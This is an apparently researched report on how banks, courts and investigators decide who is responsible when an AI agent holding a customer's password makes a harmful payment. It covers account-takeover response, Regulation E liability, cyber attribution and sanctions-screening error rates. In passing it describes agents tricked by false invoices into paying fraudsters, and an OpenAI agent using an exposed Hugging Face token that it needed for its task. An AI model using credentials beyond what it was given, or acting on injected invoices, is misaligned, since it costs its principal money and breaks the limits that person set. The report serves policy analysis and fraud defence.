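In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a federal court in Washington had to decide whether a jury could hear evidence from Reactor, a clustering program made by the company Chainalysis. Prosecutors relied partly on the program in their case against Roman Sterlingov, whom they accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. The defence argued that nobody had established how often the program was wrong, and a Chainalysis witness acknowledged she knew of no scientific study of its error rate.

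Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024, and the jury convicted Sterlingov the following month. Moss found the method reliable enough for a jury to consider alongside the other evidence, which is a lower standard than proof that every address in a cluster belongs there. The decision also concerned Bitcoin and a service with a very large number of transactions, so a court might reasonably be more doubtful about a cluster of six addresses that an agent had used for a week.

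Investigators needed more than clustering to identify Sterlingov. They traced early payments for the service's web address back to exchange accounts connected with him, so the link to a person came from a company's customer records. In the importer's case, the equivalent record is the wallet service's application form, which lists the finance manager's name even if she never saw it.

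## Bank practice: how account takeover is handled when the customer is innocent

An application form in the finance manager's name doesn't show that she filled it in. Banks regularly face the same problem in account takeover, a fraud in which an outsider gains control of a customer's account and the records name the victim. Account takeover is therefore the closest tested model for an AI agent that misuses the login its principal gave it, or that an outsider has hijacked.

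The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) describes how takeovers usually work. A criminal pretends to work for the bank, or builds a copy of its website, and gets the customer to reveal her password and one-time code. He logs in, often changes the password to lock her out, and quickly wires the money to other accounts, many of them linked to cryptocurrency wallets.

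### What the bank needs to know at each step

Banks differ in the details, but a full response has seven steps.

| Step | What the bank does | What it needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices an unfamiliar device or a new payee, or hears from the customer | Something looks wrong |
| Block | Ends open sessions and cancels the password or the trusted device | The suspicion is reasonable |
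| Verify | Contacts the customer by another route | She is the real customer |
| Replace | Issues new credentials | She is the only one who will receive them |
| Recall | Asks the receiving bank to hold or return the money | The payment was probably fraudulent, and where it went |
| Reimburse | Decides who bears the loss | Whether the customer authorised the payment |
| Report | Tells the financial intelligence unit | What happened, with a suspect's name if there is one |

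Only reimbursement normally depends on who acted. To decide it, the bank needs to know whether the customer or somebody she had authorised made the payment, but it doesn't need the thief's name.

An agent that works for a customer and has her password is harder to detect than a thief. A thief who changes the password often alerts her, but the agent has no need to change it. Software can recognise some agents by how they type and click, but researchers haven't tested this on a login that a person and an agent share.

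Blocking does little harm if the bank cancels the login but leaves the account open, because wages and rent still go through. Some banks, however, may freeze the whole account. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives an example in which the bank's systems do this as soon as a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. A freeze could make the importer miss payroll.

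The bank needs to verify the customer through a channel that the intruder doesn't control. An agent that reads her email and text messages could receive the bank's questions and codes, so a phone call or a visit to a branch is safer. The FBI tells victims to replace every credential the intruder may have seen, including service accounts and certificates, and to change the password on any other account that uses it. The importer should probably also replace the API key that its six agents share.

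The FBI also advises victims to ask their bank immediately for a recall and a hold-harmless letter, which protects the receiving bank from claims if it returns the money. A recall doesn't require anyone to identify the culprit, but someone should be fairly sure that there was a fraud. If the purchasing agent had simply ordered too much stock, a recall for fraud could freeze an honest supplier's account.

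The importer's bank sent the money to a wallet in the company's own name. A recall might recover whatever is still there, but the bank can't recall the payments made from the wallet to the fraudster.

A bank can report a takeover without naming a suspect, but it usually knows only part of what happened. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) describes a FinCEN study of more than 33,000 reports on cryptocurrency investment scams, in which each institution typically saw only one phase of a scam.

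### How much of the money banks freeze

Between January and late November 2025, the FBI received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeovers, with losses of over $262 million, an average of about $51,000 per complaint. The FBI's figure for the full year was $359.7 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The true losses are probably much higher, because these totals include only what victims reported, and only 13 per cent of scams reach federal agencies, according to Pape's *Banks see $68 billion in scam losses Washington misses* (2026).

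If a false invoice deceived the importer's agent, the loss would fit better under business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to get a company to pay him. The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses from this type of fraud in 2025.

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks receiving banks to freeze money that victims were tricked into sending. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that in 2025 the team handled 3,574 incidents involving transfers to US accounts, with losses of $833.0 million, of which banks froze $507.0 million (61 per cent). Security Point Break (2026) reports the team's overall total as 3,900 incidents and $1.16 billion, of which banks froze $679 million (58 per cent). The difference suggests that banks froze a little over half of the money in the remaining cases, which were presumably transfers abroad.

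These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a takeover victim will get back 61 per cent of her money. The team pursues only incidents that meet its criteria, and the domestic ones averaged about $233,000. The figures cover every kind of fraudulent transfer, so the rate for takeovers alone could be higher or lower. Frozen money may also take a long time to reach the victim, or go to someone else with a claim to it.

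### Did the consumer authorise her agent's payment?

Suppose a teacher gives an AI agent her bank password so it can pay her bills, and $3,000 goes to a stranger. Her rights depend on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and limits US consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers.

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If a thief stole her login, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if she takes longer. If she hasn't told the bank within 60 days of the statement that first shows an unauthorised transfer, she may have to bear all later losses that an earlier report would have prevented.

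The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rule, explains in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* that a customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. An account agreement can't raise them either. A bank whose agreement forbids customers to share passwords with agents therefore can't use that clause alone to make the teacher pay for a hacker's transfers.

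A customer loses this protection if she gave somebody access. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* uses the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave. She is fully liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

This exception may not cover software. It applies when a customer gives access to a "person", which the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* (2016) limits to human beings and organisations. An AI agent is neither, so the teacher might argue that she gave no person her password and that the bank must refund her.

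But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also uses the word "person". If the agent isn't a person, a court could treat it as the teacher's tool, which would mean she initiated the payment herself. The court could instead decide that the company running the agent initiated the payment, and that she had given the company access. She would probably lose in either case.

The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) notes that banks can also be liable for an "incorrect" transfer. That term fits a bank that sends the wrong amount better than one that follows an agent's instruction exactly, so it may not help a consumer whose agent made a mistake.

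There is apparently no official answer on whether giving an agent access triggers the exception, or on what happens if the agent exceeds its authority or somebody compromises it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats these as open questions. In January it said that federal regulators had issued no specific guidance. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, still found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the CFPB as of November 2026.

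The law firm Goodwin is more confident in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, calling the matter "largely settled" between customers and banks. In its view, a customer who shares her login with a person or an AI system has to accept the results, unless she had told the bank she was withdrawing permission or the bank didn't follow its own security procedures. This prediction is probably right for an agent that simply makes a mistake. The Association's doubts still deserve weight because its members are banks, which would benefit if the exception clearly applied.

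The result also depends on how the money was lost:

| How the teacher lost $3,000 | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a bill | She bears the loss |
| A false bill deceived the agent | She probably bears the loss, but this is less certain |
| A hacker stole her password from the agent's company and used it | The transfer is unauthorised, and she loses at most $50 if she reports it in time |
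| The agent paid after she had told the bank to stop accepting its payments | The transfer is probably unauthorised |

The hacking case has the most support, because the CFPB gives a close parallel. In its example, a consumer has a good reason to share her account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a fraudster gets them by hacking into that company. The fraudster's transfer is still unauthorised.

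The false bill is harder to classify because the fraudster never has the password and instead tricks software into using it. The CFPB's guidance covers a different case, in which criminals trick consumers into revealing their login details.

All four payments could look the same to the teacher's bank. Under the Act, the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised, so unclear records should help her. But once she says she gave the agent her password, the bank has much of the proof it needs. She may then need records from the agent's company to show that a hacker made the payment.

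The bank must still investigate promptly and reasonably. In 2019 the CFPB found that one institution had failed to do so when it rejected disputes just because the customers had paid the same merchants before. Earlier payments would be equally weak evidence about an agent, which may have paid the same merchant correctly for months before overpaying.

The result can also depend on the method of payment. Takeover thieves often use wires, and it is disputed how far the Act covers them. The CFPB's view is that the Act covers the parts of the process that aren't themselves a wire transfer, and Gygi (2025) argues that courts should treat this view as binding.

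Cards offer more protection, because the major US networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorised transactions. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists a protection that American Express launched in April 2026 as the first from a card scheme specifically for agents' purchases. Neither would help the teacher if the agent had paid by bank transfer.

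### Why the importer has less protection

Regulation E covers accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't cover the importer's. The importer's payments come under state laws modeled on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Those laws can leave a company with the loss if its bank followed the agreed security procedure.

Proof of who acted may therefore help the importer less than the teacher. Even if investigators proved that an outsider had used the finance manager's password, the bank could answer that it had checked the password and code as agreed. The dispute would then be about the security procedure. A rule that a second employee must approve large transfers could have stopped the payments if the agent didn't also have that employee's login.

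The importer should tell the bank as soon as it suspects the agent, without waiting to learn whether there was a hacker. Telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission strengthens the importer's position on later payments and gives the bank a reason to cancel the password immediately.

### Unauthorised and tricked payments in Britain

British law distinguishes payments the customer didn't authorise from payments a criminal tricked her into making. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 govern the unauthorised ones. Payment Expert (2026) explains that a payment requires the customer's explicit consent, and that this rule was designed for people making deliberate decisions.

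An agent may instead have a standing instruction. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an importer's agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. If a criminal sends the agent an invoice that copies the details of a real order, the payment fits the instruction, although nobody at the company wanted it. In comments published by Pinsent Masons, the lawyer Malcolm Dowden says the central problem is deciding when such a payment exceeds the customer's authority.

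A separate policy covers authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that are victims of it. A 40-person importer would be too large to qualify. The teacher could qualify, but the policy was written for cases in which the criminal deceives the customer, and in her case he deceived the agent. If her bank also treated the payment as authorised because she had let the agent pay her bills, she could be left without reimbursement under either set of rules.

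In July 2026 the UK government consulted on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for AI agents. It acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate such agents and may not suit them.

### When the customer lets the agent back in

In an ordinary takeover, the customer wants the intruder gone, but a customer who uses an AI agent may want to keep it and undo only one payment. When the bank asks whether anyone else has her password, she may say no because she doesn't think of software as someone else. The bank should ask specifically about AI agents and other programs.

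She may also notice the problem later than a takeover victim would. Her password still works, and the bad payment appears among dozens of others the agent made correctly. If the agent also sorts her email, she may never see the bank's alert. If she reports the payment more than 60 days after the statement, she could lose the protection she would otherwise have against a hacker.

A new password solves the problem only until the agent gets it. The customer may give it to the agent so that her bills are paid on time, or her browser may save it where the agent can use it. If a false invoice deceived the agent before, another could deceive it again. The bank might then be less suspicious of the next payment than of the last, because it would see a verified customer with new credentials.

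Giving agents separate access would avoid much of this. Under the UK's Open Banking system, regulated firms can start payments from a customer's account through the bank's software interface, with her consent. The government also proposes giving these firms the right to lodge a mandate for a series of payments. If an agent worked through such a mandate, the bank could cancel the mandate without blocking the customer's login. This would help only if agents used the system, since a customer could still give an agent her password.

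For agents that do have a password, the bank should change the usual order of steps. At the importer, it would cancel the finance manager's login at once but issue a new one only after the company had removed the old password from the agent's settings and stopped the agent from reading her email. Another employee could approve payroll in the meantime.

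## Cyber investigators' practice: graded claims about who did it

The importer's bank can cancel the finance manager's password without knowing who misused it, but anyone who wants to sue or punish somebody for the theft has to say who did it. Analysts who investigate computer intrusions call this attribution, and they have practised it on human hackers for decades. Good attribution produces several limited claims, each with its own degree of confidence, instead of one accusation.

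### From a clue to a suspect

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, reject the idea that investigators either solve a case or fail. The analysts they interviewed distrusted fixed checklists because every case differs, but a careful investigation usually includes these steps:

1. Collect indicators, the technical traces of an intrusion. These include network addresses, the digital fingerprints of files and characteristic sequences of actions.
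2. Group related activity under a neutral label before naming anyone. According to TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, the security company tracks clusters of activity early and gives a group its final name only when the data support one. Anthropic's label GTG-1002 works in a similar way.
3. Write down rival explanations and look for evidence against each. For the importer, these are a deceived agent, a dishonest employee and an outsider with the password.
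4. State the conclusion and how confident the analysts are in it.

Analysts separate the questions of which machine launched the attack, who operated it, and who directed the operator. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, argues that which answer matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A company that only wants to keep an intruder out may never need a name. Slowik, an analyst quoted by The Record, says that security companies care mainly about how a group works, while the public wants to know who it is.

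Estonia's government confused these questions after attacks on the country's websites in 2007. Eichensehr (2020) recounts that the prime minister appeared to accuse the Russian government because some of the traffic came from its servers. The defence minister later said there wasn't enough evidence of a government role. Someone who traced an attack to the importer's office could make the same mistake by blaming the importer on that basis alone.

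A 2014 report by the security company CrowdStrike shows how much work it can take to trace an intrusion from a machine to an organisation. According to Rid and Buchanan, a researcher found the nickname "cpyy" in a series of intrusions and used registration records to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. Details in photos from a folder called "office" in Chen's online album then led the researcher to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. The case is convincing because different kinds of evidence agree.

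### What "high confidence" means

*A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), published by the US intelligence community, defines three levels of confidence in an attribution. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt and no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and only circumstantial evidence supports the alternatives. Low confidence means more than half the evidence points one way, but important information is missing.

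Security companies define confidence terms somewhat differently, so a bank that receives a "high confidence" warning should ask which definition the sender uses. In Sophos' *Confidence Assessment*, for example, a high-confidence judgement requires good sources, few assumptions and little sign of deception, but it may still be wrong.

Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* reports that the governments it studied gave a confidence level or likelihood in only a few of their public accusations.

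### Planted clues at the 2018 Winter Olympics

Careful analysts look for deception because intruders sometimes plant evidence that implicates somebody else, known as a false flag. In 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed an attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda. Investigators later attributed the attack to Russia, as Eichensehr notes.

The makers of Olympic Destroyer hid their false clues much deeper. The malware disrupted the website and Wi-Fi of the Winter Olympics in South Korea during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Within days, security companies found resemblances to North Korean, Chinese and Russian malware.

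The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools usually leave a small block of data in the Windows programs they build, recording which versions of the tools were used. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that this block exactly matched one from an earlier Lazarus program, a match that seemed almost as distinctive as a fingerprint.

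But the intruders' other methods didn't fit Lazarus, so the researchers checked the block against the rest of the program. The block described tools from the 1990s, while the code had features that only much newer tools would have produced. Somebody had copied the block from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence, not members of Lazarus, over this attack and several others, though an indictment is only an accusation.

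The researchers found the error by comparing an easily forged clue with one that was harder to forge. With AI agents, the easily forged clue might be the label a browser sends to a website, since anyone can copy a label that names a well-known agent. The harder one might be a cryptographic signature, which requires the agent's secret key. A stolen API key can mislead investigators as badly as a planted clue, even if the thief never meant to frame anyone.

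A false flag can also work without fooling the experts. The Cipher Brief points out that the goal may be to make the public doubt the attribution. A dishonest principal could similarly plant just enough evidence of a hacker to make a bank hesitate.

### Different names for the same intruders

Competent teams sometimes disagree about which acts belong to the same campaign. Rid and Buchanan found that companies used different methods to decide where one campaign ended and another began, so one company might describe a larger campaign than another. Each company also sees mainly its own customers' networks.

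In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a list matching their names for the same groups, though each company kept its own names. Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard, for example, is CrowdStrike's Cozy Bear. CrowdStrike said the two companies had already worked through more than 80 groups. Some of the confusion was only about names, but the analysts also had to compare evidence to establish which groups matched.

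The importer's bank and its AI provider would probably disagree too, because the bank would group activity by account and the provider would group it by API key. If they compared only their conclusions, they might not notice that they meant different things by "the suspicious activity". They should compare the individual payments and API calls.

### Five statements about an agent

The scheme below adapts this practice to AI agents. It is a proposal made here, not an established standard, and nobody has tested it. Investigators would make five separate statements and give each its own confidence level. Suppose the importer's bank and the wallet service have compared records for a day, but the AI provider hasn't answered yet:

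| Statement | Evidence so far | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| These acts belong together | All the transfers went to one wallet, which then paid the same few addresses | High |
| An agent did them | Text appeared in the bank's forms without key presses, and the pointer jumped between buttons | Moderate |
| This provider account ran it | The importer has an account, but nobody has checked the log | Low |
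| These other accounts are also in use | The wallet is in the company's name and received its money | High for this wallet |
| This principal intended it | Nothing yet rules out a deceived agent, a dishonest employee or a thief | None |

The levels can change independently. If the provider finds the wallet's address in a session under the importer's key, at the right time and from the importer's usual network address, confidence in naming the provider account rises sharply. A false invoice in the same session would make it less likely that an employee planned the theft. An employee's instruction to hide the payments would make that more likely, but it would count against that employee and not automatically against the company.

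The statement about other accounts needs a confidence level for each account and a separate one for whether the list is complete. Investigators may be nearly certain that the agent uses one wallet but not know whether it uses others.

A complete accusation is also less certain than its parts. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that the payments belong together. If they do, the investigators are 80 per cent sure which provider account ran the agent, and if that is also right, 70 per cent sure that the account's owner intended the theft. The chance that all three claims are right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. A report that gave only one figure could easily hide this difference.

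### Which clues still work

Several clues that help to identify human hackers, such as working hours, are weaker when an agent does the work. US prosecutors alleged that five Chinese military hackers turned off their remote connections at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a pattern that matched business hours in Shanghai. An agent can work through the night or follow any timetable its principal chooses.

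Even with human hackers, such clues were never enough by themselves. In *The Cyber-Intelligence Nexus*, Geary considers an attack during Moscow business hours, from a Russian network address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. She concludes that many Russian hackers could fit that description.

The words in an agent's code or messages also reveal little about where its principal lives, because a language model can produce convincing slang in many languages. Such clues were more useful in 2014, when Kaspersky found Spanish slang in a spying program called Careto and thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to have used it.

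Habits may identify the model or the software around it instead of the principal. Unrelated customers who give the same model similar tasks may produce similar attacks, and a customer who changes the software may look like a different attacker. This is a reason for some caution about the outside researchers' attribution of the May activity on Hugging Face.

The skill an attack required also narrows the list of suspects less than it used to. Rid and Buchanan argued that only a few governments could have tested Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, because testing it required rare equipment. That reasoning still holds for attacks that need such equipment, but it is weaker for attacks that need only programming skill, since a customer can now get much of that skill from a model.

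Motive can mislead investigators, who often ask who would benefit from an attack. One of OpenAI's agents used an exposed Hugging Face token because it needed a file for its task, without anyone having to want that result. If a fraudster deceived the importer's agent, the records would lead to the importer even though the motive was the fraudster's.

The AI provider's logs can make up for some of these losses. Investigators of human hackers can sometimes get registration records and logs from a company that rented out a server, but those logs rarely contain the hacker's instructions. A model session may contain both the instructions and the agent's answers. The timing and language of a person's instructions may also be more informative than anything the victim saw.

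Investigators can also use logs to clear a suspect. If the importer's complete log for the relevant hour shows no session that dealt with the wallet, that is strong evidence that the importer's account with that provider didn't run the agent. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the provider has deleted the text or never kept it.

### What each response would need

The proposal also matches each response to the statement it depends on. The levels rest on judgements of how much harm a mistake would do, and a regulator or court might reasonably set them differently.

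| Response | What investigators should establish | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment for a few hours | The payment belongs with the suspicious acts | Low |
| Block one API key or login | That credential played a part in the acts | Low, or moderate if several programs share it |
| Suspend a whole provider account | That account ran the agent | Moderate |
| Freeze another bank account or wallet | That particular account is in use for the harm | Moderate, for each account |
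| Freeze all of a firm's funds | The firm controls the accounts and intended the harm | High |
| Accuse the firm publicly | The firm intended the harm | High |

Most of these responses don't depend on whether an agent or a person acted. The bank, for example, should hold a fraudulent payment either way. The distinction does matter for some decisions, such as whether a provider should suspend an account for running the agent, whether to ask an AI provider for logs, and whether it is safe to give the finance manager a new password.

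A court may want to freeze a firm's funds to keep money available for a victim of the firm's carelessness. For that kind of freeze, the court would need evidence of carelessness rather than intent, as well as evidence of the likely damages, and it could limit the freeze to that amount.

The law already requires different amounts of proof for different actions, though it doesn't use this scale. Eichensehr explains that a US indictment requires probable cause, while economic sanctions require substantial evidence. Davis says in *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* that international law in effect demands proof beyond reasonable doubt for countermeasures between states. US sanctions can freeze a firm's funds, yet they require less proof than the proposed standard for a full freeze.

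Eichensehr also wants governments that accuse other states to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check the accusation. A bank usually can't publish a customer's records, but it could tell the customer which statement a freeze depends on, unless the law forbids it. The importer could then answer the suspicion, for example by showing that it never opened the wallet.

### When there is no time

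Defenders of quick action can object that this takes too long. Garzoni (2024), in *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*, describes attribution as the conclusion of an investigation that may last years. Rid and Buchanan accept that faster attribution is lower in quality. An agent could empty the importer's account in minutes, and investigators who waited for high confidence would then have no money left to freeze.

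A step that is easy to reverse needs less proof. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss that blocking it would prevent, and *H* the harm from blocking it by mistake. Blocking does more good than harm on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*L* + *H*).

Holding a payment and freezing a whole company need different standards of proof, as these invented figures show. If holding an honest $18,400 payment for four hours would cost the importer and its supplier $500, the bank should hold the payment when the chance of fraud is above about 3 per cent. If the bank could save the same $18,400 only by freezing the whole company, and a mistaken freeze would cost $100,000, the chance of fraud would have to be above 84 per cent.

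This reply answers most of the objection for short holds and single credentials. It is weaker for longer holds, because the bank can return the money later but can't undo a missed payroll or a lost supplier. *H* grows with every day of the freeze, so the required probability grows too. A hold that begins on low confidence should therefore expire automatically unless the bank finds better evidence first.

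## Measured error rates in money-laundering alerts and sanctions name matching

A bank needs to know how often its warnings are right before it can weigh the chance of fraud against the harm of a mistaken freeze. Nobody appears to have measured this for warnings about AI agents in real bank accounts. But banks have long used two automatic systems that flag people, one that looks for signs of money laundering in transactions and one that compares names with a sanctions list.

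### How the software flags people

Transaction monitoring uses rules and scores. A rule might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a week, because US banks must report larger ones and criminals split deposits to avoid the report. A score adds up weaker signs, such as a new payee or a sudden rise in spending, and flags the customer when the total passes a limit.

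Either method produces an alert, which a bank employee reviews. If the activity looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report, or SAR. Baer (2017) described this process to Congress on behalf of the banking industry in *Greg Baer Testimony*. He said compliance officers have strong reasons to file as many SARs as they can, since a "defensive" report protects the bank if the customer later turns out to be a criminal.

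Sanctions screening starts from a list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. Americans generally cannot legally do business with anyone on it. Because people spell the same name in different ways, screening software usually accepts approximate matches. It gives each pair of names a similarity score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A common measure, edit distance, counts how many letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other.

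Suppose the list includes an invented arms dealer called Viktor Malenko. His name has 14 characters, counting the space, so replacing one letter gives a score of 93 and replacing two gives 86.

| Threshold | Spellings of his name that it newly catches | Strangers that it newly catches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Viktor Malenko | Anyone else called Viktor Malenko |
| 90 | Victor Malenko, Wiktor Malenko | Viktor Marenko |
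| 85 | Victor Malenco | Victor Marenko, Viktor Milenka |

"Victor Malenko", who may be the arms dealer, and "Viktor Marenko", who isn't, both score 93, so no threshold can separate them. An exact match is also weak evidence, because thousands or even tens of thousands of people may share a first and last name, according to the CFPB's *Statement regarding the advisory opinion to curb false identity matching*. To tell such people apart, a bank needs more information, such as a date of birth.

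### A 2025 test of name matching

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, measured the trade-off between false matches and missed matches at the Federal Reserve Board, using 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from US sanctions lists. They compared each one with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar entry belonging to somebody else, and an unrelated entry. When they raised the threshold from 80 to 95, the older matching methods flagged fewer false matches but missed many more true ones. On average, these methods gave similar entries belonging to somebody else about the same scores as plausible variants.

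Large language models were much better at the close cases. Across those thresholds, they made 92 per cent fewer false matches than the best of the older methods and found 11 per cent more true ones. But they took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which the older methods finished in 0.007 seconds. Sending only the uncertain pairs to a language model cut the time by 45 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

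These results are useful for comparing methods, but they don't give an error rate for a bank. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to help write the close variants, and they left out people's names. Half of the test pairs were true matches, but hardly any of a bank's customers are on the sanctions list, so a method that is nearly perfect in this test could still produce mostly false alerts at a bank.

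### The claim that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false

Companies that sell screening software often say that 90 to 95 per cent of alerts are false, but it is unclear where that range first came from. Verifex's post *How we built a sanctions screening API* makes the claim about sanctions alerts and gives no source beside the number. The post also credits the Federal Reserve's best result to GPT-4o, which Allen and Hatfield used to make test data and excluded from their main comparison.

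The claim also describes precision, not the false-positive rate. If a bank flags 1,000 of its million customers and 950 of those flagged are innocent, 95 per cent of its alerts are false, but it has flagged fewer than one in a thousand of its innocent customers.

The closest measurement of error rates in money-laundering alerts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents US banks. In 2017 the 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. If each report came from one alert, 96 per cent of alerts led to no report. The actual share is less certain because several alerts about a customer can lead to a single report, and some reports begin with an employee's suspicion rather than an alert.

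Even an exact count wouldn't show how many flagged customers were innocent. Analysts presumably close some alerts about real launderers and report some honest customers. To find the true error rate, someone would have to investigate a random sample of closed alerts as thoroughly as a criminal case.

The consultancy EY (2018) interviewed banks in Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere and found that the share of alerts that became reports hadn't improved since 2014. It also found a growing difference between retail and corporate banking, so a single industry-wide percentage probably hides a lot of variation.

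The popular range may be too low for sanctions alerts. The Bank Policy Institute reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004 per cent, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had found no listed customer at all. But the Institute doesn't make clear whether the rate is a share of alerts or of all the names and payments the banks screened. If it is a share of everything screened, it mainly reflects how rare listed customers are.

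The alert figures are also old. In 2017, Baer put the number of SARs at almost two million a year, less than half of FinCEN's 2025 count. The share of alerts that lead to a report could have risen or fallen since then.

### Unused reports and frozen accounts

In 2017 Europol, the EU's police agency, found that investigators looked further into only about 10 per cent of the suspicious transaction reports filed, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. TaxLive's *Europol report on anti money laundering framework trends developments and recommendations* states that EU financial intelligence units received almost a million reports in 2014, over 65 per cent of them in the UK and the Netherlands. Dutch firms report transactions that are merely unusual, and officials decide afterwards which are suspicious, so the 10 per cent figure combines countries with different standards for filing a report.

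American figures are similar or lower. Greg Baer told the Senate in 2018 that fewer than 10 per cent of SARs led to any follow-up (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Of the banks in the Institute's study that kept count, the median bank had further inquiries from investigators about 4 per cent of its SARs.

These percentages probably understate how useful the reports are. American investigators can search SARs directly, so a bank may never learn that one of its reports helped. When banks proposed raising the dollar thresholds for filing, law enforcement agencies told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that they were concerned about receiving fewer reports. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* points out that reviewers also tend to judge a SAR by how clear and complete it is when the bank files it, which doesn't show whether it helped anyone.

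People often confuse a false alert, an unused report and a wrongly frozen account. Suppose the importer's bank gets an alert about a transfer to the wallet service. If an analyst finds an ordinary explanation, the alert was false, and the company may notice a short delay or nothing. If the analyst files a SAR that no investigator reads, the report is unused, but the suspicion may have been correct. If the bank blocks the account and the company did nothing wrong, 40 people may go unpaid.

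The studies by the Institute and Europol count alerts and reports, not frozen accounts. Analysts close most alerts without acting against the customer, so a finding that 95 per cent of alerts are false doesn't mean that 95 per cent of frozen accounts belong to innocent people.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

A false match does more damage when a company passes it on without checking it. TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, charged an extra fee to compare consumers' first and last names with the OFAC list and put an alert on the credit report of anyone who matched (*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2021).

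In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a California car dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a Nissan. The dealer's credit check produced an alert, and a salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name. Ramirez called the Treasury, which referred him to TransUnion, where staff repeatedly told him his report had no alert, according to the court record TransUnion (2020) filed. He later cancelled a trip to Mexico. TransUnion eventually removed the alert.

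TransUnion already knew about the problem because a jury had ordered it to pay damages after it matched Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. TransUnion then began to require an exact name match and to call each match "potential", but it still didn't compare dates of birth. The stricter rule would have prevented the Cortez match but not the one for Ramirez, whose first and last names were the same as a listed person's. In *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the Ninth Circuit found that TransUnion could have run more accurate searches. TransUnion couldn't confirm that even one of the alerts it had sold was correct.

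Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people, including himself. All of them had asked for their credit files and received a letter like his between January and July 2011. The number leaves out anyone with an alert who didn't ask for their file in those seven months. It also isn't an error rate, because the opinion doesn't give the number of people TransUnion screened.

A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only people who had suffered concrete harm could sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 members of the group to businesses during those months, and the majority held that this harm was close enough to defamation to count. The other 6,332 couldn't sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion hadn't shared theirs in that period. The majority compared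 them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a drawer. Justice Thomas dissented, arguing that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the alerts in only seven months, so the others had faced a real risk.

The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law and decided only who could sue, so it didn't approve name-only matching. Later in 2021, the CFPB took the position in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* that a credit reporting agency that matches people by name alone isn't using reasonable procedures.

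The ruling could also affect people whom a company wrongly links to an AI agent. If a bank kept an internal list of customers whose agents it suspected, an innocent customer on the list might have no federal claim for damages until the bank shared her name or acted on its suspicion. She might be able to ask a court to prevent the harm if it was likely and imminent enough, but she would first have to find out that the list existed.

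### Finding 50 accounts among 100 million

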